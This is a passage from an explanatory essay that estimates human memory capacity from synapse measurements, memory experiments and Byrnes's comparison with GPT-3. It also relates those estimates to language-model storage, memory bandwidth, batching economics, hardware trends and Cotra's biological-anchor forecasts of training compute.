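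Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed the same block of tissue again using size levels that do not overlap. They found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. This checks the statistics more than the biology, since it uses the same synapses and only ten of the pairs. Other tissue can give much lower figures. In *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, Samavat et al. (2022) report 5 sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. Half an hour after inducing a lasting strengthening of the synapses there, they found 10 sizes, or 3 bits.

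Multiplying the first figure by the number of synapses in a human brain gives

10^14 synapses × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes.

At 2 bits per synapse, the total would be 25 terabytes. Either estimate assumes that synapses throughout the human brain are like a few in a rat's hippocampus, and that each synapse stores something different. The pairs that Bartol and colleagues measured are a small exception to the second assumption, because two synapses that always end up the same size store only one number between them. Neurons that receive similar input and do similar work probably also store some of the same information, but nobody knows how much.

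A further assumption is that the brain can retrieve the information. A spike often arrives at a synapse without releasing any neurotransmitter. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten needs about 1,300 spikes to average out the noise to the precision they observed. At one spike a second, that takes more than 20 minutes. A single spike therefore cannot reveal which of the 26 strengths a synapse has.

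*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, a theoretical paper on learning through new connections, treats the number of possible synapse strengths as setting only an upper bound on storage. An ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach the bound, but a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons. In a standard model of memory called the Hopfield network, N neurons with about N^2 connections can recall roughly 0.14 × N random patterns of N bits each, which is 0.14 bits per connection. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would store 1.4 × 10^13 bits, or less than 2 terabytes. The model is far simpler than a brain, so this is only an example of how much smaller the usable amount can be.

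Counting strengths might also give too low a figure. It leaves out which neuron a growing synapse attaches to, and a choice among 10,000 candidates can store up to 13 bits. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* finds synergy among the connections of a Hopfield network, meaning that several connections together can hold more information about the stored patterns than the sum of what each holds separately. So even a perfect measurement of one synapse would give no simple way to calculate how many bits a brain stores.

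### Testing what people remember

Merkle objected to counting synapses because some of them might not add to memory. He preferred the work of Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, who ignored the brain's hardware and measured what people had learned. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimated that an adult stores about 10^9 bits.

Landauer reviewed experiments, his own and other people's, in which subjects read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, they took tests that could detect even vague memories, such as true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, because an intelligent person can guess many of the answers. Suppose people who have read a passage can fill in a missing word half the time, and people who haven't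 can do so one time in eight. The readers are four times as likely to be right, so their memory contributes log2(4), or 2 bits, for that word.

Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent on the material. According to Merkle, the answer was close to 2 bits per second whatever people were learning. Someone who kept this up for 16 hours a day over 70 years would take in

2 × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9 × 10^9 bits, or about 370 megabytes.

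People also forget, so Landauer used rates of loss as well as rates of input. Forgetting lowers the total only modestly unless people forget very quickly. At 2 bits per second, a person gains about 4.2 × 10^7 bits a year. If 5 per cent of the store disappeared every year, the total would level off where the loss equals the gain, at about 8.4 × 10^8 bits, which is still close to 10^9.

Picture recognition seems at first to call for much more storage. Standing, who studied the limits of picture memory, describes an experiment by Roger Shepard in which people saw 612 pictures for about six seconds each. Immediately afterwards they looked at pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and chose the old one 98 per cent of the time. Landauer's way of turning such scores into bits was to imagine that each picture leaves a random code in memory. With b bits there are 2^b possible codes. A person makes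 a mistake only when the new picture happens to have the same code as one of the n pictures in memory, and even then a guess will be right half the time:

share of wrong answers = ½ × (1 − e^(−n/2^b))

For 612 pictures and 2 per cent wrong answers, this gives about 15,000 possible codes, or 13.9 bits per picture. Over six seconds, that is 2.3 bits per second, very close to the rate for other material. Recognising a picture among others takes little information, because a memory that records only "a red boat near a bridge" rules out almost every other picture.

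In a harder test by Brady and colleagues (2008), subjects looked at 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours, and then chose between an object they had seen and one they had not. They were right 92 per cent of the time when the new object was of a different kind, 88 per cent when it was another example of the same kind, and 87 per cent when it was the same object in a different state or position. The formula gives 13.8 bits per picture for the first score, or 4.6 bits per second. To pass the other two tests, people must have stored additional detail. The formula gives only the minimum storage needed to explain a score, so a harder test could always reveal more. But filling the 4.7 × 10^14 bits implied by the synapse count in 70 years of waking life would take more than 300,000 bits per second.

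Language also needs little space by this kind of estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how many bits a learner must acquire to know English, and their best guess was about 12.5 million, or 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all of it, 12 million bits, is for the meanings of 40,000 words, at 300 bits a word. The sounds of those words take about 400,000 bits and syntax only about 700. The figure for meaning is very uncertain, ranging from half a million to 40 million bits. These numbers count only what a learner adds to whatever was there at birth. If children consider only a few possible grammars, a machine that starts without that restriction would need more bits than they do to settle on one.

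People act at a slightly higher information rate than Landauer's rate of memorisation. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each keystroke carries only about 1 bit, instead of the 5 or 6 it would carry if every key were equally likely. If people stored 10 bits per second throughout 70 years of waking life, they would accumulate less than 2 gigabytes. They could store more, since people also remember things they never act on.

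As Merkle notes, Landauer's tests left out skills such as riding a bicycle, and the short-term memory that people use while thinking. They also measured only how much people retain, which leaves open how large a memory people need to retain it. *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* appeared in 1988 as a reply to Landauer, who drew this distinction in the title of his answer, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. In the 1986 paper he had already speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because their hardware has much more room than the facts require.

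### Byrnes's ten gigabytes

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimates how much information a brain stores by comparing part of it with a language model. He starts from GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and guesses that it could shrink to 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much information as any person on the subjects it covers, such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and entomology, so a person would store about 1 gigabyte on those subjects. He thinks, based on brain scans and the effects of injuries, that roughly a tenth of the cortex stores this sort of knowledge, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. This is about 10^11 bits, or 0.001 bits per synapse.

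As a check, Byrnes calculates that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second would accumulate 10 gigabytes in 25 years. He suspects that this rate is too high, which is consistent with Landauer's estimate of 2 bits per second. He also questions what a much larger store would contain, because he believes that existing models that do at least a decent job of recognising speech, analysing images or controlling robots could each fit into less than a gigabyte.

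No measurement supports the guess that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person, and Byrnes says he is open to arguments that it is far off. One reader objected to the whole comparison because it assumes that a 2022 language model already stores everything a person needs for language, when the hardest part of the problem is finding out how much storage human ability requires. Byrnes replies that people are better than such models mainly at working out how to do something new, which he attributes to a different way of learning rather than to more knowledge. If he is wrong about that, the estimate of 10 gigabytes is too low.

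Byrnes also needs to explain why a brain would use 100 trillion synapses to store 100 billion bits. Part of his answer is that the brain stores some visual knowledge many times over. The first visual area of the cortex has, by his estimate, hundreds of thousands of small units, each of which handles a tiny part of the visual field and has to learn separately how to detect an edge. A convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, learns one edge detector and applies it everywhere. But this area is only 18 per cent of the cortex, and Byrnes has no similarly specific explanation for the rest. He suggests more generally that synapses do the brain's calculations as well as its storage, and that a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

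Jacob Cannell agrees that the brain probably holds much less information than its number of synapses suggests, but he argues that a machine that stored this information compactly would need more computation to use it. For instance, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its parameters to work out what is at a single point. A large table of the same scene takes more memory but gives the answer in a few steps. If the brain uses so many synapses to reduce computation, a machine with 10 gigabytes of memory might have to compute more than a brain does.

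In June 2024 Byrnes raised his estimate to 100 gigabytes or less, after the reader Gunnar Zarncke reminded him of people with exceptional memories. The American savant Kim Peek had supposedly memorised 9,000 books, or by some accounts 12,000, almost word for word. Byrnes thinks 9,000 books would take about 3 gigabytes if Peek stored them efficiently as English text, for example with one code for each word. That would still fit within 10 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and Byrnes could not tell whether Peek had also stored anything about how the pages looked.

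The 3 gigabytes alone, spread over 50 years of waking life, come to about 23 bits per second, ten times Landauer's rate. If the reports are accurate, 2 bits per second is not a limit on human memory, though it may well be typical. Peek's case gives less support for 100 gigabytes. To accumulate that much in 25 years, a person would have to store 1,000 bits every second, day and night. Byrnes raised the figure because he was no longer sure of the lower one, and it is best read as a cautious upper limit. Peek's enormous memory did not make him a great thinker. Zarncke's impression was that Peek connected what he had read much less than one might expect.

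### Room to learn

Byrnes made a second correction at the same time, because he had not clearly distinguished the useful information in a memory from the amount the memory could hold. His example is a language model whose 100 billion parameters are set at random and then trained on a single token. It contains almost no useful information, although it has room for a great deal.

He now thinks that a learner may need far more memory than it ever fills with useful knowledge, because it cannot know in advance which ideas will turn out to be right. On his account, a small part of the cortex holds the beliefs a person acts on, and the rest tracks a vast number of other possibilities, almost all of them false. Each piece of evidence makes some of these a little more likely and others a little less, and eventually one may gather enough support to become a belief. A memory with room only for the final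 beliefs could not store the evidence that builds up before then.

This would explain why engineers often get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. After training, they can discard the possibilities that turned out not to be useful. A commenter who writes as AI_WAIFU suggested that the brain holds 100 to 1,000 times less information than a language model but uses many more connections than it needs, partly because this lets it learn from less data. The extra connections would also protect it against neurons that die or misfire, a problem that chips mostly do not have.

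Nobody knows how much spare capacity a learner needs. Byrnes finds it hard to believe that this need alone could explain the brain having 1,000 times more capacity than its knowledge requires. He also expects that a working machine could mostly use a compact store, because he guesses that fewer than 1 per cent of synaptic signals involve updating unlikely possibilities. But he considers it essential for a human-level system to keep learning while it works, so it would need to keep some spare capacity.

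### How many parameters it would take

Researchers can measure directly how much a language model stores because they control its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities and employers. A date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years is one of 67,200 possibilities, so it contains about 16 bits of information, and the bits in the other facts are counted the same way. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Cutting the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce the 2-bit capacity.

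Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised this only slightly. When they used ordinary text, and more of it than a model could memorise, the model began to rely on general patterns instead. Their estimate is reasonably close to Allen-Zhu and Li's, given that Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts a model could produce from its training text, while Morris and colleagues counted everything it had memorised.

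At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could hold at most about 3.5 × 10^11 bits, or 44 gigabytes. Byrnes had assumed 100 gigabytes, so with this lower figure his method would give a person between 4 and 5 gigabytes. Dividing each estimate in bits by two gives the number of parameters a model would need to store that much. The last column assumes 16 bits of memory per parameter.

| Estimate | Bits | Parameters | Memory |
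|---|---|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi, English only | 1.2 × 10^7 | 6 × 10^6 | 12 megabytes |
| Landauer | 10^9 | 5 × 10^8 | 1 gigabyte |
| Byrnes, first estimate (10 gigabytes) | 8 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^10 | 80 gigabytes |
| Byrnes, revised estimate (100 gigabytes) | 8 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^11 | 800 gigabytes |
| Synapse count at 4.7 bits | 4.7 × 10^14 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 470 terabytes |

Current models take up eight times as much memory as the information they store, because each 16-bit parameter holds only 2 bits of knowledge. Byrnes claims that a gaming computer could run a human-level system. The 10 gigabytes of knowledge he allows for a person would fit in the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but a model that stores knowledge as inefficiently as current ones would need 80 gigabytes, or 40 at 8 bits per parameter. His claim therefore holds only if models can store knowledge more efficiently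 or a person knows less than he allows for. Landauer's figure would fit on the card many times over. The card would also have to read its memory fast enough, which is a separate problem.

The synapse count is 470,000 times Landauer's estimate. Byrnes's revised ceiling falls between them, at 800 times Landauer's estimate, and the synapse count is about 600 times that ceiling. The first gap depends on how much people store that no memory test has brought out, such as motor skills and the fine detail of sights and sounds. The learning rates in the experiments suggest that most of this gap comes from Byrnes's caution. The second gap depends on how many synapses duplicate one another, how much of their precision the brain can use, and how much of the room is there for learning. A machine can avoid the duplication by storing things once, and it doesn't need to copy the noise. Room for learning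 is harder to do without, and no experiment has measured how much of it people use.

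## Whether moving data costs more than arithmetic

A machine that can store everything a person knows must also move that information to the circuits that calculate with it. Most computers store data and do arithmetic in different places. A neural network's parameters are stored in memory chips, and the processor has to fetch each one before multiplying by it. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck and measure it by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can fetch from its memory.

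Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. In an essay quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Jacob Cannell says that ordinary processors could once fetch about one byte per operation. By about 2022, a graphics chip could do up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes, or one byte per thousand operations. Manufacturers accept the imbalance because memory costs much less per byte when they make it separately.

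The imbalance matters little if a program uses each number many times after fetching it. To multiply two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each, a chip fetches two million numbers and does a billion multiplications. But a language model writing to one person multiplies its matrices of parameters by a single column of numbers, so it does only one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it fetches. If a parameter takes up one byte, that is 2 FLOP per byte. Byrnes's gaming card can do about 80 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 97 per cent of the time.

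A brain largely avoids moving stored numbers to a separate processor because its synapses both store the numbers and compute with them. The strength of a synapse is the stored number, and the synapse uses it to scale the effect of each spike that crosses it. But each synapse serves only its own connection, which is probably why the visual cortex has to store so many copies of its edge detectors.

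### Byrnes's gaming card

Cannell thinks 10^12 bytes per second is very little, but Byrnes thinks it is plenty. He first estimated that an adult stores about 10 gigabytes, which gives

10^12 bytes per second ÷ 10^10 bytes = 100 complete readings per second.

If a thought takes 0.3 seconds, as Byrnes assumes elsewhere, the card could read everything the person knows 30 times during one thought. He says he has no tight argument that this is enough, but he considers it very likely.

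He also doubts that people consult their whole memory each time they think. In his example, Alice shows Bob a painting and asks whether it reminds him of anything. It doesn't, but when she mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade, he sees the resemblance at once. If Bob's brain compared the painting with everything he had ever seen, several times a second, he would not have needed the hint. Byrnes concludes that most memories stay inactive until a current thought leads to them. He raises the possibility that a machine built the same way would fetch only a small part of its store at a time, though its designers would have to find a way to select the right part.

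His later figure of 100 gigabytes would reduce the rate to 10 readings a second, or three per thought, if the store fit on one card. But the card's memory holds only 24 gigabytes. The rest would have to come from elsewhere in the computer over a much slower connection, so a single card could not reach that rate. Five cards could hold the whole store and would also add bandwidth, since each would read only its own 20 gigabytes, 50 times a second.

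Byrnes still stands by his 75 per cent estimate for a single card. He says that his other guesses had left enough slack to absorb the change, and that he had already lowered his confidence after hearing Cannell's criticism, before he fully understood it. He also expects a working machine to rely mostly on a compact store, and to update its record of unlikely possibilities only when something unexpected happens. If memory does turn out to be a constraint, he trusts researchers to find ways around it. These are reasonable grounds for thinking a way may exist, but none of them shows how to fit 100 gigabytes into 24. His other forecast, an 85 per cent chance that a high-end gaming computer of 2033 could run a human-level system at a fifth of human speed or faster, is easier to defend, because running at a fifth of the speed would need only a fifth as many readings per second.

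### Cannell's hundred cards

Cannell starts from the number of synapses instead of the amount of knowledge. He estimates that a network with 10^14 synapses needs about 10^14 FLOP/s. When it runs one mind at a time, it also needs about one byte from memory for each FLOP, or about 10^14 bytes per second, which is as much as a hundred gaming graphics cards can supply.

A hundred cards would still not be enough, because Cannell's figure covers bandwidth but not storage. At one byte per synapse, the network takes up 100 terabytes and a hundred cards hold only 2.4, so storing it would take more than 4,000 cards. Another reader of Byrnes's post also found memory to be the tighter limit. He counted 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times a second, and concluded that 17 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do the arithmetic. But the connections would fill 68 terabytes, and even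 48 large chips could hold only about 5 per cent of that.

Byrnes answers both by arguing that a machine need not have a counterpart for every synapse. On one theory, for example, the brain represents each thing by a random set of active neurons drawn from a huge pool, whereas a programmer could simply give each thing a serial number.

Cannell again objects that a compact store takes more computation to use. He thinks the brain's language areas and a language model compute much the same thing, and he cites experiments in which activity inside language models matched recordings from people's brains. He thinks the brain does this with a larger, sparser network that uses few of its connections at a time, while the model has a smaller network and uses all its parameters every time.

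Byrnes doubts that the match is such strong evidence. He imagines scientists who have never thought of convolutional networks studying a visual cortex that works as one. They compare it with the plainer networks they know, find similar features in similar layers, and conclude that the cortex is a plain network too. They would be wrong, and many experiments would not reveal the mistake.

Byrnes also compares the brain with GPT-3. If the brain used so many synapses to save computation, he argues, it should need fewer FLOP than GPT-3 for similar thinking about language, but it needs about four times as many even with Cannell's correction. Cannell replies that the two are equal within the uncertainty, and that the brain gets by with perhaps a hundred times less training data because it is in effect a much larger model. The extra synapses would then help the brain learn from little data rather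 than save computation. Byrnes called that position coherent but mostly wrong. A year and a half later, he accepted that a learner needs much more capacity than it fills with useful knowledge, which brings him closer to Cannell.

### A model with a trillion parameters

Mistral Large 4, a 2026 language model from the French company Mistral, shows how the same quantities compare in a real system. It is a mixture of experts: its parameters are divided into many groups, and a small part of the network selects a few groups for each token. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active for each token. The October test version had 49 billion active, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026).

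Suppose the model writes 20 tokens a second for one person, several times the speed of speech, and each parameter takes up one byte. Each token requires reading 52 gigabytes from memory and performing about 104 billion FLOP. The hardware must also store all 1.05 trillion parameters, since the next token may use different groups of them.

| | Needed for one user | One gaming card | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
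| Arithmetic | 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.03 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.04 × 10^12 bytes/s | 10^12 bytes/s | 1 |
| Storage | 1.05 × 10^12 bytes | 2.4 × 10^10 bytes | 44 |

Serving one person takes 44 cards, although an estimate in FLOP/s alone would suggest that one card could serve about 40 people. The model reads only 5 per cent of its parameters for each token, much as Byrnes supposes that a person leaves most memories dormant. This design saves a great deal of bandwidth but no storage.

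Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output, so an hour of writing at this speed costs the user 15 cents. Four chips with 288 gigabytes each could hold the model. Even at $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $8 an hour, more than fifty times what the user pays. If the price covers Mistral's costs, many people must be sharing the same chips.

### Serving many people at once

A chip can use each parameter it fetches for thousands of people before fetching the next. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, the chip designer Reiner Pope explains that each step produces one new token for everyone in a batch, and the chips read the parameters once per step, regardless of the batch's size. Without batching, he says, a token can cost a thousand times as much.

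He works out the best batch size by asking when fetching and calculating take equally long. With thousands of people in a batch, somebody will need almost every group of parameters, so the chips must fetch them all, but each person's token still uses only the active ones:

fetching time = total parameters ÷ parameters fetched per second

calculating time = people × active parameters ÷ multiplications per second

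Most AI chips can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one parameter, at 4 bits per parameter. The two times are therefore equal when

people ≈ 300 × total parameters ÷ active parameters.

Pope's example is a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that, as he describes it, uses 32 of its 256 groups at a time, or one in eight. The formula therefore gives 300 × 8, or 2,400 people. It gives about 6,000 for Mistral Large 4. Operators generally choose a somewhat larger batch than the formula gives, because real chips fall short of their theoretical speeds.

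Batching users' requests lowers the cost of each token, but the model still can't answer anyone faster than the chips can read its parameters. A chip typically needs about 20 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so operators often start a new batch at that interval. Some companies charge six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, and Pope attributes this trade-off mainly to batch size.

Some of the data can't be shared between conversations. A language model stores a record of each conversation and reads it again for every new token. Longer conversations require more fetching, and a bigger batch doesn't help because each conversation has its own record. In Pope's simple model, if conversations grow to twice the length at which fetching and arithmetic take equal time, the chips do useful arithmetic only half the time. Newer designs reduce the problem by reading only part of the record.

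Anyone using a brain-based estimate therefore needs to know how many copies of the system will be running. A company with thousands of identical copies can share each fetch of the parameters among them, so its cost per copy may come close to what the FLOP/s figure suggests. Someone running a single copy has to pay for all the storage and bandwidth. The company's saving depends on the copies using the same parameters. Byrnes considers it essential that a human-level system keep learning as it works, and if that learning changes parameters throughout the network, each copy will soon need its own set. Storing what each copy learns in a small separate set of parameters would preserve most of the saving, if that were enough for the kind of learning he has in mind.

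### Whether the chips can still improve

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods of storing parameters in fewer bits, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that the difficulty of moving data will soon end progress in hardware. He says smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help memory much less, because the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. Even among a processor's built-in memories, which use the same technology, larger ones are slower because data has farther to travel. Memory already takes up almost all the area of a chip. He thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip with 10^19 FLOP/s, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

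According to Dettmers, performance per dollar stopped improving around 2018, except for gains that manufacturers can make only once. They added circuits for multiplying matrices, moved to faster memory, and cut the size of each number from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Going lower would sacrifice either speed or storage. He expects improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also believes that equal steps in capability take exponentially more resources, which cheaper chips used to offset, so he expects scaling to last one or two more years.

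Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week later that developers are far from fully using the chips they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical maximum FLOP/s, and chips running finished models often achieve less than 10 per cent. Developers had also trained the models of the time on older hardware, before the largest clusters of new chips came into use.

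Fu's figures suggest room for perhaps a fivefold gain in training and a more than tenfold gain in running models. But a chip also uses little of its arithmetic capacity while it waits for data from memory, so part of what he counts as waste is the problem Dettmers describes. Better software can recover some of it, for example by forming larger batches or storing parameters in fewer bits, but it can't recover all of it for a single user, because there are no other users' requests to share each memory fetch.

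The chips of 2026 give each of them some support. Pope says Nvidia's Rubin chips have about 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 20 terabytes per second. Nvidia's Hopper chips of 2022 had 80 gigabytes, and if they too took about 20 milliseconds to read it, their bandwidth was about 4 terabytes per second. A fivefold increase in four years does not look like a standstill, and Pope adds that bandwidth roughly kept pace with arithmetic over the three Nvidia generations before Rubin. But Dettmers's claim is about performance for the money, and a chip that is five times faster but also costs five times as much would not contradict him. Pope also says in StationLM's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, a transcript of the same interview, that memory is "not getting hugely better".

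The larger gains have come from connecting more chips. Eight Hopper chips shared 640 gigabytes of memory, while a rack of their Blackwell successors has 10 to 20 terabytes. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives a figure of 50 terabytes for a group of 256 of Google's Ironwood chips, and forecasts a very large build-out of them for 2026. Dettmers allowed for progress of this kind until 2026 or 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong. He has set a limit too low before. As a doctoral student, he wrote that memory built in stacked layers was almost uneconomic because so much of it came out faulty. Stacked memory is now standard in leading AI chips, and his own essay lists it among the gains since 2018.

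If hardware stopped improving now, human-level machines would still be within reach unless they needed much more than existing hardware provides. Five Rubin chips supply the 10^14 bytes per second that Cannell wanted from a hundred gaming cards. About 350 Rubin chips, or two groups of Ironwood chips, could store a byte for every synapse in a brain. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers doesn't say how much computation or memory human-level intelligence would take. The claim in his title also depends partly on defining AGI to include physical work, where he thinks the main obstacle is the cost of collecting data to train robots.

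## How much computation training takes

A machine with enough speed and memory to match a brain still has to acquire its abilities. Estimates of the training compute this takes often start from Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, but they range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP because researchers disagree about what to compare training with. Some compare it with a person's upbringing, and some with the evolution of every nervous system that led to people. Others estimate what present methods would need to train a network the size of a brain.

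### A lifetime, a network and all of evolution

A newborn takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach the peak of an adult's productivity. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses this to estimate the computation in an upbringing:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would make it 10^22 to 10^26.

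The second total is for an artificial network with 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse in a brain. Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 consists of the usual two FLOP per parameter per token, plus about four more to work out each adjustment. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a language model makes the best use of a fixed training budget at about 20 tokens per parameter. A network with 10^14 parameters would therefore need 2 × 10^15 tokens, which gives

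6 × 10^14 × (2 × 10^15) = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP.

Training the network takes about a million times the brain's lifetime total of computation because the network processes much more data. It does 6 × 10^14 FLOP on each token, slightly less than the brain does in a second, but it processes 2 × 10^15 tokens, while the person has only 10^9 seconds.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes C = 120N^2, so a network a tenth the size takes a hundredth of the computation to train. A network of about 90 billion parameters would take 10^24 FLOP, the same as a lifetime. Byrnes's two estimates of human memory imply that a person's knowledge would fill a network of 40 billion or 400 billion parameters, which would take 2 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Most of the difference between the two totals therefore depends on whether a machine needs a parameter for every synapse.

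The evolutionary total covers every animal with neurons. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 600 million years, which Cotra rounds to 10^16 seconds. She assumes that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system that performed 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Including people hardly changes the result. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, a little less than the worms do, and people existed for only a tiny fraction of that time.

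Much of this computation probably did nothing to improve brains. The size of a worm population depends on how many worms the environment can support, which may be far more than were needed to test a change, and survival often depended on luck. A programmer could use smaller populations and tests in which luck matters less. However, the total leaves out all evolution before the first neurons and the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in.

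### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, for which Carlsmith wrote his report, and wanted to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. By this she meant AI that would raise economic growth from around 3 per cent a year to about 30. It might take over a wide range of jobs, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. She based her figures on the methods of 2020, plus two to five years of design work.

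She considered six hypotheses, each tying training compute to something in biology. Three of them assume an ordinary neural network that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient. She estimated from existing networks that it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. These three hypotheses differ only in the "horizon length", which is roughly how long a model must run, at human speed, before it is clear whether one version did better than another. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every token, but one that runs a business might get none for years.

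The training compute is then

FLOP/s × seconds per horizon × number of horizons.

Cotra estimated the number of horizons as about 1,700 × N^0.8, or 6.5 × 10^14 for this network. With a horizon of one year, the total is

10^16 × (3.2 × 10^7) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

Her medians differ somewhat from products like this one because she combined a range of values for each quantity.

| Hypothesis | Main assumption | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
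|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | An upbringing, with a large allowance for worse methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, and feedback after about 5 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
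| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

Cotra considered horizons as long as a year because she thought transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, makes the same kind of small adjustment after every example and needs far more experience than a person does. She doubted that researchers would soon design a replacement that learns as well as people do. Instead, training would have to find a network that is itself a good learner, a process called meta-learning. Evolution selected animals for their ability to learn, and a generation typically lasted months or years. Her naive guess was that comparing two artificial learners could take as long as a generation.

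She applied the same reasoning to a smaller problem, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. With a horizon of an hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, she got 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. She thought this explained why nobody had yet built such a model, but the lack of a suitable method could also explain it.

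Several things could shorten the horizon. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to a good result, without waiting for the result. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and then combine them. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts 20 minutes or more. Its skill at fast combat largely made up for its mediocre long-term strategy.

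If a task mixes short skills with long ones, the effective horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills that take a second, the same share of what remains goes to skills that take about ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent, but 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent. That is about 150,000 times as long, and the training compute rises in proportion. Cotra had no measurement to determine the share, and called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

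She gave the lifetime hypothesis a weight of only 5 per cent, even after multiplying the 10^24 by about a thousand. One reason was that machines already needed far more data than people. Another was that Paul Christiano had found, in an informal comparison, that human artefacts typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. AlphaStar, a system that played the game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019 at a cost of around $1 million, and she argued that if a few thousand times that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company should already have paid for it. This last argument depends on companies knowing which training run to pay for, so it is evidence against a cheap method that everyone knows about but little evidence against one that nobody has found.

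The genome hypothesis starts from the fact that evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. If the part of training that needs feedback over years has only that much information to find, it needs far fewer examples. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design a network in which each parameter controlled millions of operations. She was more open to using the genome to estimate how much of the training must have a long horizon. But on that assumption, a model that learned video games quickly would have cost only two or three million dollars in 2020, and nobody had produced one.

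### Critics and hindsight

Cotra combined these totals with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. According to the writer Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (2022), she put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

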